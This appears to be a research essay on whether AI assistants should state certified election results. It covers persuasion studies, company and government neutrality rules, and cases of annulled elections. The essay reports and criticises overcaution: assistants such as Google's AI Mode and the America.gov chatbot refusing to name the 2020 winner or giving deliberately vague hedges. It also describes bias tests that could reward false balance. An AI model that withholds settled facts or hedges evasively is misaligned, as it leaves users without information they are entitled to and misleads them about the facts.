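Most of these experiments required participants to pay attention. Carey and colleagues, for instance, kept each article on the screen for at least ten seconds and asked a question about it. Scientific American reported that outside experts admired their experiments but doubted whether a single message could do much for people surrounded by misinformation from talk radio, television and social media.

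A large experiment in Texas supports that doubt. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a study by Thad Kousser and colleagues of roughly 148,000 voters around Houston before the 2024 election. A computer model had classified them as conservatives who probably distrusted election administration. About half received postcards, text messages, online videos and television spots explaining how officials enforce the state's election laws. A month into the campaign, a survey of about 6,400 of the voters found no rise in general confidence and no fall in the belief that noncitizens often vote. Trust in voting by mail may have risen slightly.

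The experiment cannot show whether the voters ignored the messages or read them and were not persuaded. The first explanation would be more encouraging for the use of AI assistants, because someone who asks who won in 2020 has chosen the subject and is waiting for an answer. That person is more like a participant in a survey experiment than someone who gets a postcard. Still, few of the Texas voters would ever have asked an assistant to explain election security, and the people who do ask may be easier to persuade.

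Messages that raise trust in elections can also lower turnout. In a field experiment with 14,000 registered voters before the 2022 midterms, Cao and Athey (2024) found that messages stressing oversight by both parties raised trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. They suggest that moderates who worried less about the other party felt less need to vote. Turnout is therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant's answers have strengthened or weakened consent.

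### Sending users to officials

An assistant that answers "Who won?" with a link to an election office relies on the user to follow the link and believe what the office says. In a national survey by Gaudette and colleagues, about half of respondents did not choose state and local officials as a trusted source on elections, although they could choose as many sources as they liked. The link is unlikely to convince someone who thinks officials helped to steal the election.

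Telling people that a source is official can backfire. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2022) tested messages with "#TrustedInfo", a slogan promoting election officials as the reliable source of election information. The slogan lowered trust unless participants knew the messenger and shared the messenger's party. People responded well to officials who were relatable or local, but officials who were famous among their colleagues meant nothing to the general public. By that standard, the Federal Election Commission, where Google's AI Mode sent some users in October 2026, is a poor place to send a sceptic.

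These results do not contradict the success of the officials' videos, because the videos showed viewers what officials do to protect the vote, while a user who gets only a link sees an institution's name and has to look for the explanation. But explanations from officials sometimes fail too. *Electoral Crisis Communications* reports that officials' messages did not significantly reduce worries caused by disinformation, however transparent the messages were.

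The evidence supports an answer that names the winner, explains one or two safeguards and cites people a sceptic has reason to believe. For 2020, an assistant could say that Biden won, that Georgia recounted all its paper ballots by hand, and that Trump's attorney general found no evidence of widespread fraud. No experiment has compared such an answer with a link alone. But a user can read it in a few seconds, and it combines the two kinds of information that made Republicans in Carey and colleagues' experiment more likely to accept Biden's victory.

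A link below an answer like this can still be useful for people who want to check it, but the company has to monitor where the link leads. Carey and colleagues used CISA's explanations, as did Linegar and colleagues, but the agency has since stopped helping states respond to election misinformation.

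## What developers' and governments' neutrality rules require

How often AI assistants avoid answering questions about election results depends partly on the rules companies write for their own models and the rules governments write for the AI they buy or regulate. One way to compare these rules is to ask how an assistant that followed them would answer "Who won in 2020?" and "Was the 2020 election stolen?" The second question is harder because it repeats a current political accusation, which a cautious company could mistake for a matter of opinion.

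OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company's models should behave. Google has announced election policies for its products, and xAI has published standing instructions for Grok. A July 2025 US executive order covers the language models that federal agencies buy, and the European Commission has issued election guidelines for the largest online platforms and search engines. None of these texts forbids a plain answer to either question, but most allow a non-answer.

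| Rule | "Who won in 2020?" | "Was the 2020 election stolen?" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Requires a plain answer by default | Requires a plain "no" by default |
| Anthropic's constitution | Requires a plain answer by default | Requires a plain "no" by default |
| Google's 2026 election policy | Permits a plain answer | Permits a plain answer |
| xAI's 2025 instructions for Grok | Permit a plain answer | Permit one, after a search for sources on every side |
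| US procurement order | Requires any answer to be true, but does not clearly rule out a refusal | The same |
| EU election guidelines | Permit a plain answer or a link to official results | The same |

### Facts and opinions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

The Model Spec calls for objectivity. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version, which instructed the assistant to focus on factual accuracy and fairly represent "significant viewpoints from reliable sources". For a question such as whether to keep the Electoral College, that means a two-sided answer. The words "from reliable sources" count against a two-sided answer about the 2020 result, even though tens of millions of Americans think fraud decided the election, because the courts, recounts and audits agree that it didn't. The Model Spec also calls for giving each view attention in proportion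 to the evidence for it.

OpenAI is more specific in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). It calls election officials "the authority on voting rules and certified results", and it designs ChatGPT not to hide relevant facts to nudge people in a political direction. An assistant that followed both principles would name Biden as the winner in 2020. But a company could argue that a cautious refusal isn't meant to nudge anyone.

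ChatGPT has plainly said at least once that the 2020 election was not stolen. San Diego State University keeps that reply, from September 2024, which cited audits, recounts and court rulings. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This matters for loaded questions such as "How did the Democrats steal the 2020 election?"

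But the rule that the model should take an objective point of view is only a default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed rules from defaults that can be overridden by users or developers, meaning businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the objective point of view among the defaults that developers can override. A bank can therefore tell its chatbot to avoid elections, which is sensible, but a government agency can give the same instruction to a chatbot meant to answer questions about government.

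Models also don't always follow their rules. When OpenAI measured how well its models followed the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That test covered every part of the Spec that deals with text, so it doesn't show how often the models fail to follow its rules on elections.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Under it, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum and offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, while staying accurate on politically sensitive subjects. It also treats "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. In the 2024 test by Angwin and colleagues, Claude described the Georgia fraud allegations as "a complex political issue", a reply that would fail that standard.

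Businesses that build on Claude can restrict the topics it discusses too, but under its constitution Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why. This should make users less likely to take a refusal as a comment on the vote count.

### What Google and xAI have published

Google's policy has changed more than its rivals', from blanket silence in 2024 to a promise in 2026 to show official voting data and live results. The new policy does not specify how Google's products should respond to questions about a past result that a president still disputes.

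In February 2026, Google's AI search began giving some users only links. States United found the change more pronounced for election questions than for others. When asked why, Google's AI cited accuracy but also making AI search more profitable. A model usually has no access to its developer's reasons, so this answer is very weak evidence of why Google made the change.

Google's models are also unusually reluctant to take political positions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, repeating each question up to five times if a chatbot declined. Only Gemini consistently refused, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Declining to give an opinion is reasonable on quiz topics such as abortion and globalisation, but a model trained to avoid political opinions may also avoid facts that sound political.

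xAI's instructions for Grok, which it began publishing in May 2025, contained no rule about election results. Versions from that summer told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or subjective claims, and to assume that viewpoints in the media were biased. On "Was the 2020 election stolen?", this could lead Grok to set Trump's claims beside the court rulings as though they were equals. Grok could also follow the instruction and still answer "no", because consulting every side doesn't oblige it to split the difference.

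Published instructions are a weak guide to a chatbot's answers if its owner changes them at will. In July 2025, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Elon Musk, who controls Grok's developer, xAI, apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version gave low fertility rates as the answer instead, according to Brookings.

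### How companies score political bias

Companies test their models for political bias, and the scores affect which answers they train the models to give. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a test with about 500 prompts. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that the company never defined "bias". OpenAI's graders mark down behaviours including expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotions, covering contested topics one-sidedly, and refusing to answer without justification.

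A refusal to answer about 2020 would therefore lose points, but a hedge might not. If a grader treats "Was the 2020 election stolen?" as a contested topic, a plain "no" looks one-sided and "there are strong views on both sides" looks balanced. The plain "no" should score well if the grader treats the answer as an established fact. Someone must decide which questions are settled before the test can reward the right answer.

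Anthropic's November 2025 test of Claude uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach the same subject from opposite political sides. Another AI model checks whether Claude engages equally well with both prompts and, separately, whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether Claude refuses.

Comparing an assistant's answers to paired requests works well when the requests are to defend and attack a health care law. It could go wrong with a hypothetical pair such as "Explain why the 2020 result was legitimate" and "Explain why the 2020 result was fraudulent". An accurate assistant would answer the first fully and correct the second, so its answers would look uneven. An assistant that hedged on both would look even-handed and also get credit for acknowledging opposing views. The problem doesn't arise if every pair concerns policy or values. A company could check for such hedging with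 a separate set of questions about settled facts, giving full marks only to plain, correct answers.

Brookings criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as too opaque for outsiders to assess. The criticism applies more to OpenAI's test, because Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions. Brookings also wants a shared industry standard, but some of the remedies it discusses would do harm if companies applied them to certified results. For example, it cites Stanford researchers who suggest that companies approximate neutrality by methods such as refusing political queries. That could be good advice for questions about which party is better, but not for questions about who won an election.

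### The "woke AI" order and the European guidelines

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

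The order's examples of ideology include systemic racism and unconscious bias, as Brookings notes, but not election results. "Biden won" is a historical fact, so the order's first principle supports saying it. Hedging is harder to defend, because the reliable information about the 2020 election is neither incomplete nor contradictory. The principle does not clearly cover a refusal, since an assistant that declines to answer has told the user nothing false.

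The order leaves enforcement to agencies that answer to a president who says he won the 2020 election. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model. It also told them to give users a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can end the contract of a vendor that doesn't comply and charge it for removing the model. A vendor can be fairly sure that refusing to say who won will annoy fewer officials than answering "Biden won," which some may not treat as truth-seeking.

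The European Commission's guidelines, published in March 2024 under the Digital Services Act, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They recommend that companies base AI-generated election information as far as possible on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, warn users about possible errors, and direct them to official information. The guidelines aren't binding, though the Commission can ask a company that ignores them to show that its own measures work as well.

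An assistant that names the winner and links to the electoral authority follows this advice. On a literal reading, an assistant that supplies only the link does too. The Commission was mainly worried about chatbots that invent facts, and redirecting users is an easy way to prevent that.

### America.gov as a test

America.gov shows how such principles work when the government itself runs the assistant. Trump launched the site, which uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, on September 29, 2026, to help people find federal information and services. When the Associated Press asked it about the 2020 election that day, it plainly answered the harder question of whether fraud changed the result. It said that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome" (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). Senator Adam Schiff,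 a Democrat, posted a screenshot in which it named Biden as the winner.

The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about 2020, the site replied that it could not answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply about whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The next morning Lotz asked who had won, and the site replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results", but a colleague in Arkansas got Biden's name and the electoral vote totals.

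Answers about January 6, 2021, changed in a similar way. On the first day, the chatbot contradicted Trump's account of the attack. On the second, it refused to answer some users, including one who asked only what official government documents record about that day. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was again answering that people had broken into the Capitol and that Biden had won. In *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election*, Bode (2026) also reports getting Biden's name from the site in late October, so the refusals seem to have been temporary.

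While they lasted, the refusals didn't fit the site's description of its job, which was to answer questions about government services and "official information". The National Archives publishes the 2020 electoral vote, and impeachments are in the records of Congress. The chatbot also kept contradicting Trump on other subjects. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that on September 30, when the chatbot was declining to discuss past elections, it still rejected the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. Users could easily connect this selective silence with the president.

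Nobody outside the government knows why the refusals happened. The headline on Weissert's article attributes them to the White House, but the reporting establishes only their timing. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a question close to the model's limit for "too political" might be answered on one try and refused on the next. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently. The site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours, which could explain why colleagues got different replies at the same time. But random variation doesn't easily explain why refusals first appeared during the launch, after several news organisations had received direct answers. A hurried new instruction seems more likely, though it could have been a general rule against political questions that also blocked factual ones.

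The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. Lotz asked the General Services Administration, a federal agency, about the site's guardrails, but it did not immediately reply. The chatbot refused to reveal its instructions. The public therefore cannot check whether the government follows its own truth-seeking principle.

### Documented pressure and inferred motives

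Some of the pressure on companies is documented. The procurement order puts federal contracts at risk. In July 2025, after chatbots ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta and suggested that such answers might be deceptive business practices. That inquiry was about an opinion, but a company's lawyers could reasonably expect the next one to be about a fact that the president disputes.

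There is much less evidence that such pressure has changed what assistants tell the public. Brookings lists tech companies' gestures towards Trump, such as Apple's gift of a plaque on a gold base and Amazon's $40 million fee for a documentary about Melania Trump. But its researchers found no sign that mainstream chatbots had become more conservative, except for Grok, and even Grok scored as an "establishment liberal" on one of the two quizzes they used. They ran the quizzes, which did not ask about election results, about a year before the 2026 incidents.

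Bode infers from AI Mode's answers about other years that Google's silence on 2020 was probably "an active choice", and also cites the company's deference to Trump over place names. That deference is documented, but no instruction to hide the 2020 result has become public, and Bode acknowledges that the failure may have been a mistake.

Companies have an incentive to stay silent even if no official contacts them. A plain answer about 2020 will anger some users and perhaps the president, while most people who get a vague answer will look elsewhere. The complaints about AI Mode in October, which Google acted on within a day, suggest that silence now has a downside too, at least when users can see that the company is silent about only one side's defeat.

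## The arguments over silence, tested on annulled elections

A company that keeps its assistant quiet about election results can offer better reasons than fear of angering a president. It can point out that language models make mistakes and that an assistant seen as partisan may lose users it could have informed. It can also argue that a handful of firms should not settle political disputes for hundreds of millions of people, when officials and courts already have the job of declaring winners. People on both sides usually argue about the 2020 US election, in which the certified result survived every check. But courts in Austria, Kenya, Malawi and Romania have annulled declared results, and a good policy has to work in those cases too.

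### Errors repeated to millions of people

Users of the social network X often ask chatbots whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* (2026) examined more than 1.5 million such requests to Grok and Perplexity from 2025. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. A newspaper can print a correction after a mistake, but an assistant may give the same wrong answer in millions of private conversations before anyone notices, a risk it avoids by refusing to answer.

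But viral posts are hard to judge, even for professionals. *Fact-check?* cites a later analysis of 188 posts in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The winner of a certified election is much easier to determine, because an assistant can look it up in an official record. The risk of error is a good reason to make an assistant check that record first and name no winner while officials are still counting, but a poor reason to withhold a result that has stood for six years.

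### Whether a few companies should decide

He and colleagues note that only a few companies can afford to build and run large models, and cite a warning that whoever configures them could gain "disproportionate influence over public discourse". The philosopher Hannah Arendt's 1967 essay "Truth and Politics" offers a deeper reason for this worry. Arendt thought that factual truth is in a sense coercive, because nobody can bargain over a fact or vote it down, while politics depends on debate. She also thought that truth-tellers have to stand outside the struggle for power, as judges and scholars try to. A company that lobbies the government and sells it software does not meet that condition.

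This objection is strong against a company that weighs the evidence about an election itself and announces a verdict, but much weaker against one that repeats what election officials and courts have decided. Almanac publishers have printed election results for generations, and nobody thinks they certified them. Leaving the decision to officials means accepting it once they have made it, and a company can do that while telling people what the decision was.

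A company that stays silent still has influence. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. In the United States in 2026, the president disputes the 2020 result, so silence about it suits him better than it suits his opponents. Elsewhere, silence might help a weak opposition that lost fairly and will not admit it.

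Officials do not always deserve this deference, because a declared result is a settled fact only when the evidence also supports it. In July 2024, Venezuela's electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro re-elected but did not publish results by polling station. The opposition released tally sheets from most of the voting machines, which showed that Edmundo González had won easily. An assistant that answered "Maduro won" would have repeated the official declaration and misled the user. It should have said who declared Maduro the winner, what the council had failed to publish and what the tally sheets showed.

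### Users who think an assistant is partisan

The best evidence that a reputation for bias makes an assistant less useful comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation.

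Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read nothing. Another read a general warning that AI can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The last group read the same message plus facts about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They also saw a photograph of him with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever politician the participant was likely to oppose.

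On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no message and by 0.86 among those who had read the strongest one. That message cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The shorter message about the opposing party reduced the effect nearly as much, while the general warning made no measurable difference.

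People who had read the strongest message stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing more. Afterwards they trusted AI chatbots slightly less, by 0.10 standard deviations, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no clear difference between Republicans and Democrats in how much the message reduced persuasion.

A company therefore has good reason to avoid a partisan reputation, but the experiment doesn't show that naming election winners would create one. Participants heard about the supposed bias from the researchers, not from anything ChatGPT had said, and the conversations were about economics. About 72% of the persuasive effect also survived the strongest message, so an assistant that refuses to answer loses the whole effect to avoid losing about 28% of it. Refusing doesn't reliably protect a company's reputation either,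 since AI Mode's silence led people to accuse Google of favouring Trump.

A related worry is that users who dislike an answer will switch to an assistant that shares their politics. He and colleagues let 293 Americans choose between their left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checking chatbots, and 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are more likely to be Republicans, and people who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when participants knew the answers came from Grok, but reactions to Perplexity's did not.

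Openly conservative chatbots already exist. When Brookings asked several chatbots to rate the parties from 0 to 100, Arya, made by the social network Gab, gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20. Truth Search, on Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but still scored left of centre on both political quizzes. It runs on Perplexity's technology, so a user who leaves a mainstream assistant for it may get much the same answers.

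No one has measured how many people would stop using an assistant because it said Biden won. Some probably would. But more than a third of the conservatives in the study by He and colleagues chose the left-leaning chatbot, so not all partisans insist on a source from their own side.

### Neutrality about values and about facts

The political philosopher John Rawls wrote that a state should not favour any "comprehensive doctrine", meaning a general view of what is right or what makes a life good. Fisher and colleagues start from this principle and apply it to AI companies. A vote total is not part of any such doctrine, so Catholics, atheists, socialists and libertarians can all accept that Biden received more electoral votes than Trump.

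Rawls also developed the idea of public reason, which holds that citizens and officials arguing about basic political questions should offer reasons that others could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. Those reasons can draw on common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". People who disagree about values therefore need some agreed facts before they can reason together. Rawls was writing mainly about judges, legislators and candidates, so his theory places no direct duty on a software company. But it shows that neutrality about values does not require neutrality about who won.

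If rejection were enough to make a fact controversial, any large group could remove it from public debate by refusing to believe it. That is the problem with an argument someone who favours silence could make from the words "not controversial", since tens of millions of Americans reject the 2020 result. Rawls offers a better standard by tracing reasonable disagreement to causes such as conflicting evidence and values that are hard to weigh against each other. People disagree about the Electoral College for those reasons, but the evidence on who won in 2020 does not conflict in that way.

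If AI assistants declined to name the winner whenever a result was disputed, a losing candidate could keep them from naming the winner by alleging fraud instead of conceding. This would reward candidates for alleging fraud. Requiring the dispute to reach a certain size would not solve the problem, because candidates would then have a reason to make the dispute that large.

Arendt, whose essay supports the worry about powerful companies, also warned against treating facts as opinions. She recounts that the French statesman Georges Clemenceau was asked what historians would say about the causes of the First World War. He did not know, but was certain they would not say that Belgium invaded Germany. People can hold very different opinions about the war as long as they respect such facts. Arendt observed that people who dislike a fact often recast it as an opinion, which saves them from having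 to disprove it. The government's chatbot did something similar in September 2026 when it classed election results as "political commentary".

How a company classifies a question can determine the answer, even when the company's intentions are good. Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing, answering beside the point, and presenting all reasonable viewpoints. In their tests, they wanted direct answers to 44 practical questions about voting, and GPT-4o gave them 88.6% of the time. On political conspiracy theories raised in good faith, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 82.4% of the time, which they counted as a success. "Who won in 2020?" resembles the voting questions, while "Was the 2020 election stolen?" resembles the conspiracy theories. If a developer followed this scheme without a separate check for settled facts, its model could answer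 the first question plainly and give a two-sided answer to the second. Fisher and colleagues warn about this kind of false balance.

Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as fair and clear, though not useful, because users can easily see that the model has declined. In October 2026, users of AI Mode could see that it had declined but not why, and many guessed at the reason wrongly, or at least without proof. A refusal can therefore mislead without containing a false statement, as in the invented example based on Bayes' rule. This objection applies mainly to selective silence, which Fisher and colleagues also say can make a system biased as a whole.

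### Fox's defence of neutral reporting

An American court has considered whether a news organisation can avoid responsibility for false claims about the 2020 presidential election by saying it only reported them. Fox News had broadcast claims that Dominion Voting Systems, which makes voting machines, had rigged the election. When Dominion sued for defamation, Fox argued that it had neutrally covered newsworthy allegations by the president and his lawyers.

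In March 2023 Eric Davis, a judge in Delaware, rejected this defence. He found that New York law, which applied to the case, did not recognise a privilege for neutral reporting, and that the evidence did not show that Fox's reporting was disinterested. He also ruled that the statements about Dominion were false. A jury would have decided whether Fox had knowingly or recklessly aired falsehoods, but Fox settled for $787.5 million as the trial was about to open.

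The ruling protects a company's reputation but does not require anyone to say who won an election. It bears most directly on two-sided answers. An assistant that repeats an allegation about a named company or election worker may not escape blame by adding "some people say". A plain statement that Biden won carries almost no risk of defamation, although a cautious lawyer might conclude that silence is safest because a refusal defames no one.

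### Four declared results that courts annulled

Annulments are rare. According to the Mail & Guardian, Malawi was only the fifth country where courts overturned a president's victory. But annulments are the hardest test of the view that assistants should state results, because an assistant that treats every declaration as final will sometimes be wrong. This table gives invented answers that would have been accurate just before and just after each ruling.

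| Election | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, May 2016 runoff | "Officials declared Alexander Van der Bellen the winner by 30,863 votes. The Constitutional Court is considering a challenge." | "Nobody has won yet. The court annulled the runoff because officials mishandled postal votes and released results early. No witness reported signs of manipulation." |
| Kenya, August 2017 | "The electoral commission declared Uhuru Kenyatta re-elected with 54% of the vote. Raila Odinga has challenged the result in the Supreme Court." | "The Supreme Court annulled the result and ordered a new election within 60 days. It has not yet published its full reasons." |
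| Malawi, May 2019 | "The electoral commission declared Peter Mutharika re-elected with 38.57% of the vote. A court is hearing claims of serious irregularities." | "The court annulled the result because of widespread irregularities and ordered a new election within 150 days." |
| Romania, November 2024 first round | "Călin Georgescu and Elena Lasconi took the top two places and will meet in a runoff. The Constitutional Court has confirmed the result." | "The court has now annulled the whole election because of how the campaign was run and paid for. Romania will have to vote again." |

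Austrian law allowed an election to be annulled without proof of fraud. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2016) found that 77,769 postal votes came from 11 districts where officials had broken the counting rules, for instance by opening envelopes too early. That was more than twice the winning margin. If every one had gone to the losing candidate, Norbert Hofer, he would have won by 53,738 votes. The judges annulled the runoff because this was theoretically possible, though they did not think it had happened or was even likely. Van der Bellen, the original winner, won the repeat vote in December with 53.8%, as the Austrian Constitutional Court later recorded. An assistant would have been wrong about the law if it still named him the winner in August, and it would have had no evidence for calling the May election stolen.

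In *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2017), the Supreme Court of Kenya declared the presidential election result "invalid, null and void" and promised its reasons within 21 days. During those weeks, an AI assistant could say what the court had ordered but not exactly what had gone wrong. *Kenya’s annulled presidential election* (Mutuma, 2021) gives the declared result as 54% to 44%, so a large lead does not by itself make a result safe from annulment. Odinga boycotted the new election in October, and Kenyatta won it.

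Malawi provides the best argument for caution. Mutharika governed for more than eight months between being declared the winner and the court ruling that annulled his election. His nearest rival, Lazarus Chakwera, had officially won 35.41% of the vote (The EastAfrican, *Malawi judges rely on Kenyan case to nullify presidential poll*). In February 2020 the judges found that Mutharika was "not duly elected" (Good Authority, *A Malawi court just ordered a do-over presidential election*, 2020). One judge said the irregularities were so grave that the result "can’t be trusted as the will of voters" (Daily Maverick, *Malawi ConCourt ruling*). The country's highest court upheld the decision in May, and Chakwera won the new election in June.

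An assistant that dismissed the complaints in 2019 because the commission had declared a winner would have misled its users about the country's most important political dispute. An assistant that said nothing would also have failed them, because they would not have learned that a court was examining the evidence. The accurate answer would have named the declared winner and described the court case.

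In Romania, the correct answer to whether the first-round result stood changed twice within about a week. According to the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) by the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body of legal experts, the court ordered a recount on November 28, confirmed the result on December 2 and annulled it on December 6, two days after the government declassified intelligence reports about the campaign. The judges cited undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI to manipulate voters. They did not say that officials had miscounted the ballots. An assistant that relied on information from December 3 would have confidently told users on December 7 that the result stood, although the court had annulled it the day before.

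Lawyers still disagree about whether the Romanian judges were right to annul the election. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning". The Venice Commission declined to judge the case, but said voters must be able to trust that their vote is final and that courts should cancel elections only in very exceptional circumstances. In *Inadmissibility decision concerning Romania* (March 2025), the European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint because the right he relied on covers elections to legislatures, not to Romania's presidency. An assistant should not present that ruling as approval of the annulment. It should state plainly that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election, and give both sides if the user asks whether it should have.

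In all four countries, a sentence that named the authority that declared the result and gave the status of any legal challenge would have been accurate at every stage. But a company could misuse this wording. If its assistant said that Obama "won" in 2012 but that "officials declared" Biden the winner in 2020, the difference would imply doubt about Biden's win. The wording should depend on whether a court can still change the result. No court can now change the 2012 or 2020 result, so the assistant should use the same wording for both.

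### When a reopened inquiry unsettles a fact

Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal investigators have reopened questions about the 2020 election. The largest known inquiry is in Fulton County, Georgia. In February 2026, a judge unsealed the affidavit used to justify seizing ballots there. In it, an FBI agent alleged that the county lacked images of some ballots and had scanned others more than once. The agent argued that such failures would be crimes if intentional, whether or not they affected the outcome. In March, the president of Arizona's senate said he had given a federal grand jury records of the senate's review of the 2020 count. Investigators have not publicly produced evidence that Trump won either state.

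An open inquiry is not enough to make a fact uncertain. The challenges in Austria, Kenya and Malawi went to courts that could annul the result, and the losing side in Austria filed its case within a week of the declaration. No court can now annul the 2020 election, and the term Biden won ended in January 2025, so the legal answer to who won cannot change.

New evidence could in principle show that certified totals were wrong, but to change the outcome it would have to affect a great many votes. Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes. Without its 16 electoral votes, he would still have had 290, and he needed 270. The results in two more states, such as Arizona and Wisconsin, would also have to be reversed to bring him down to a 269–269 tie. Proof that Fulton County kept poor records, or even that Trump carried Georgia, would not show that Trump won the presidency.

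The decision to investigate is itself evidence of a flawed election only if officials would have been less likely to investigate a sound one. These officials answer to a president who has insisted for six years that he won, so they might well have investigated even if the election had been sound. Users can therefore learn little from their decision.

A company should still decide in advance what would change its assistant's answer, or the assistant's confidence in the result becomes dogma. A reasonable standard is evidence that outsiders can inspect, that covers enough votes to affect the outcome, and that has held up in court or in an independent recount. Until such evidence appears, an assistant can keep saying that Biden won. If a user asks about the missing images or the repeated scans, the assistant should explain the allegation and how it relates to the hand count.

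### The remaining policies compared

Blanket silence would have kept an assistant from naming a winner whose victory a court later annulled. It also treats all parties alike, and users who know about the rule have little reason to infer anything from an assistant's silence. But nobody gets an answer, including people who want to know whether a court has just cancelled their election. The policy makes sense for an assistant that can't search for recent news, but it is hard to justify for a search tool, whose users came for facts.

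**Redirection** depends on the quality of the page it leads to. In Kenya and Malawi, a link to the electoral commission would have sent people to the body whose declaration the judges had just annulled. A link to the court would have been more accurate, but Malawi's judgment ran to 500 pages. Redirection works best when the information changes by the hour and the official page keeps up, as on election night. For a result from years ago, it mostly adds a step that some users will not take.

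Stating the result, its source and its legal status, and addressing the user's doubt, would have worked in every case here, including Venezuela. Suppose an Austrian had asked in August 2016 whether someone had rigged the runoff against Hofer. The assistant could have answered that the Constitutional Court annulled the vote because officials broke the rules on postal ballots, that none of the witnesses had noticed any manipulation, and that Austrians would vote again. Hofer's supporters would have learned that their complaint about procedure was justified, and Van der Bellen's supporters would have learned that nobody had shown he cheated.

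This policy demands the most work. Someone has to track court rulings around the world and apply the same wording to every party and country. In the days after an election, the assistant also needs live search, which sometimes fails. When it does, the assistant can say it couldn't check the result just now and give a link. According to Google, a fault of roughly this kind caused AI Mode's silence about 2020. If AI Mode had admitted the fault, users would have had an explanation for the missing answer that was unrelated to whether Biden won.
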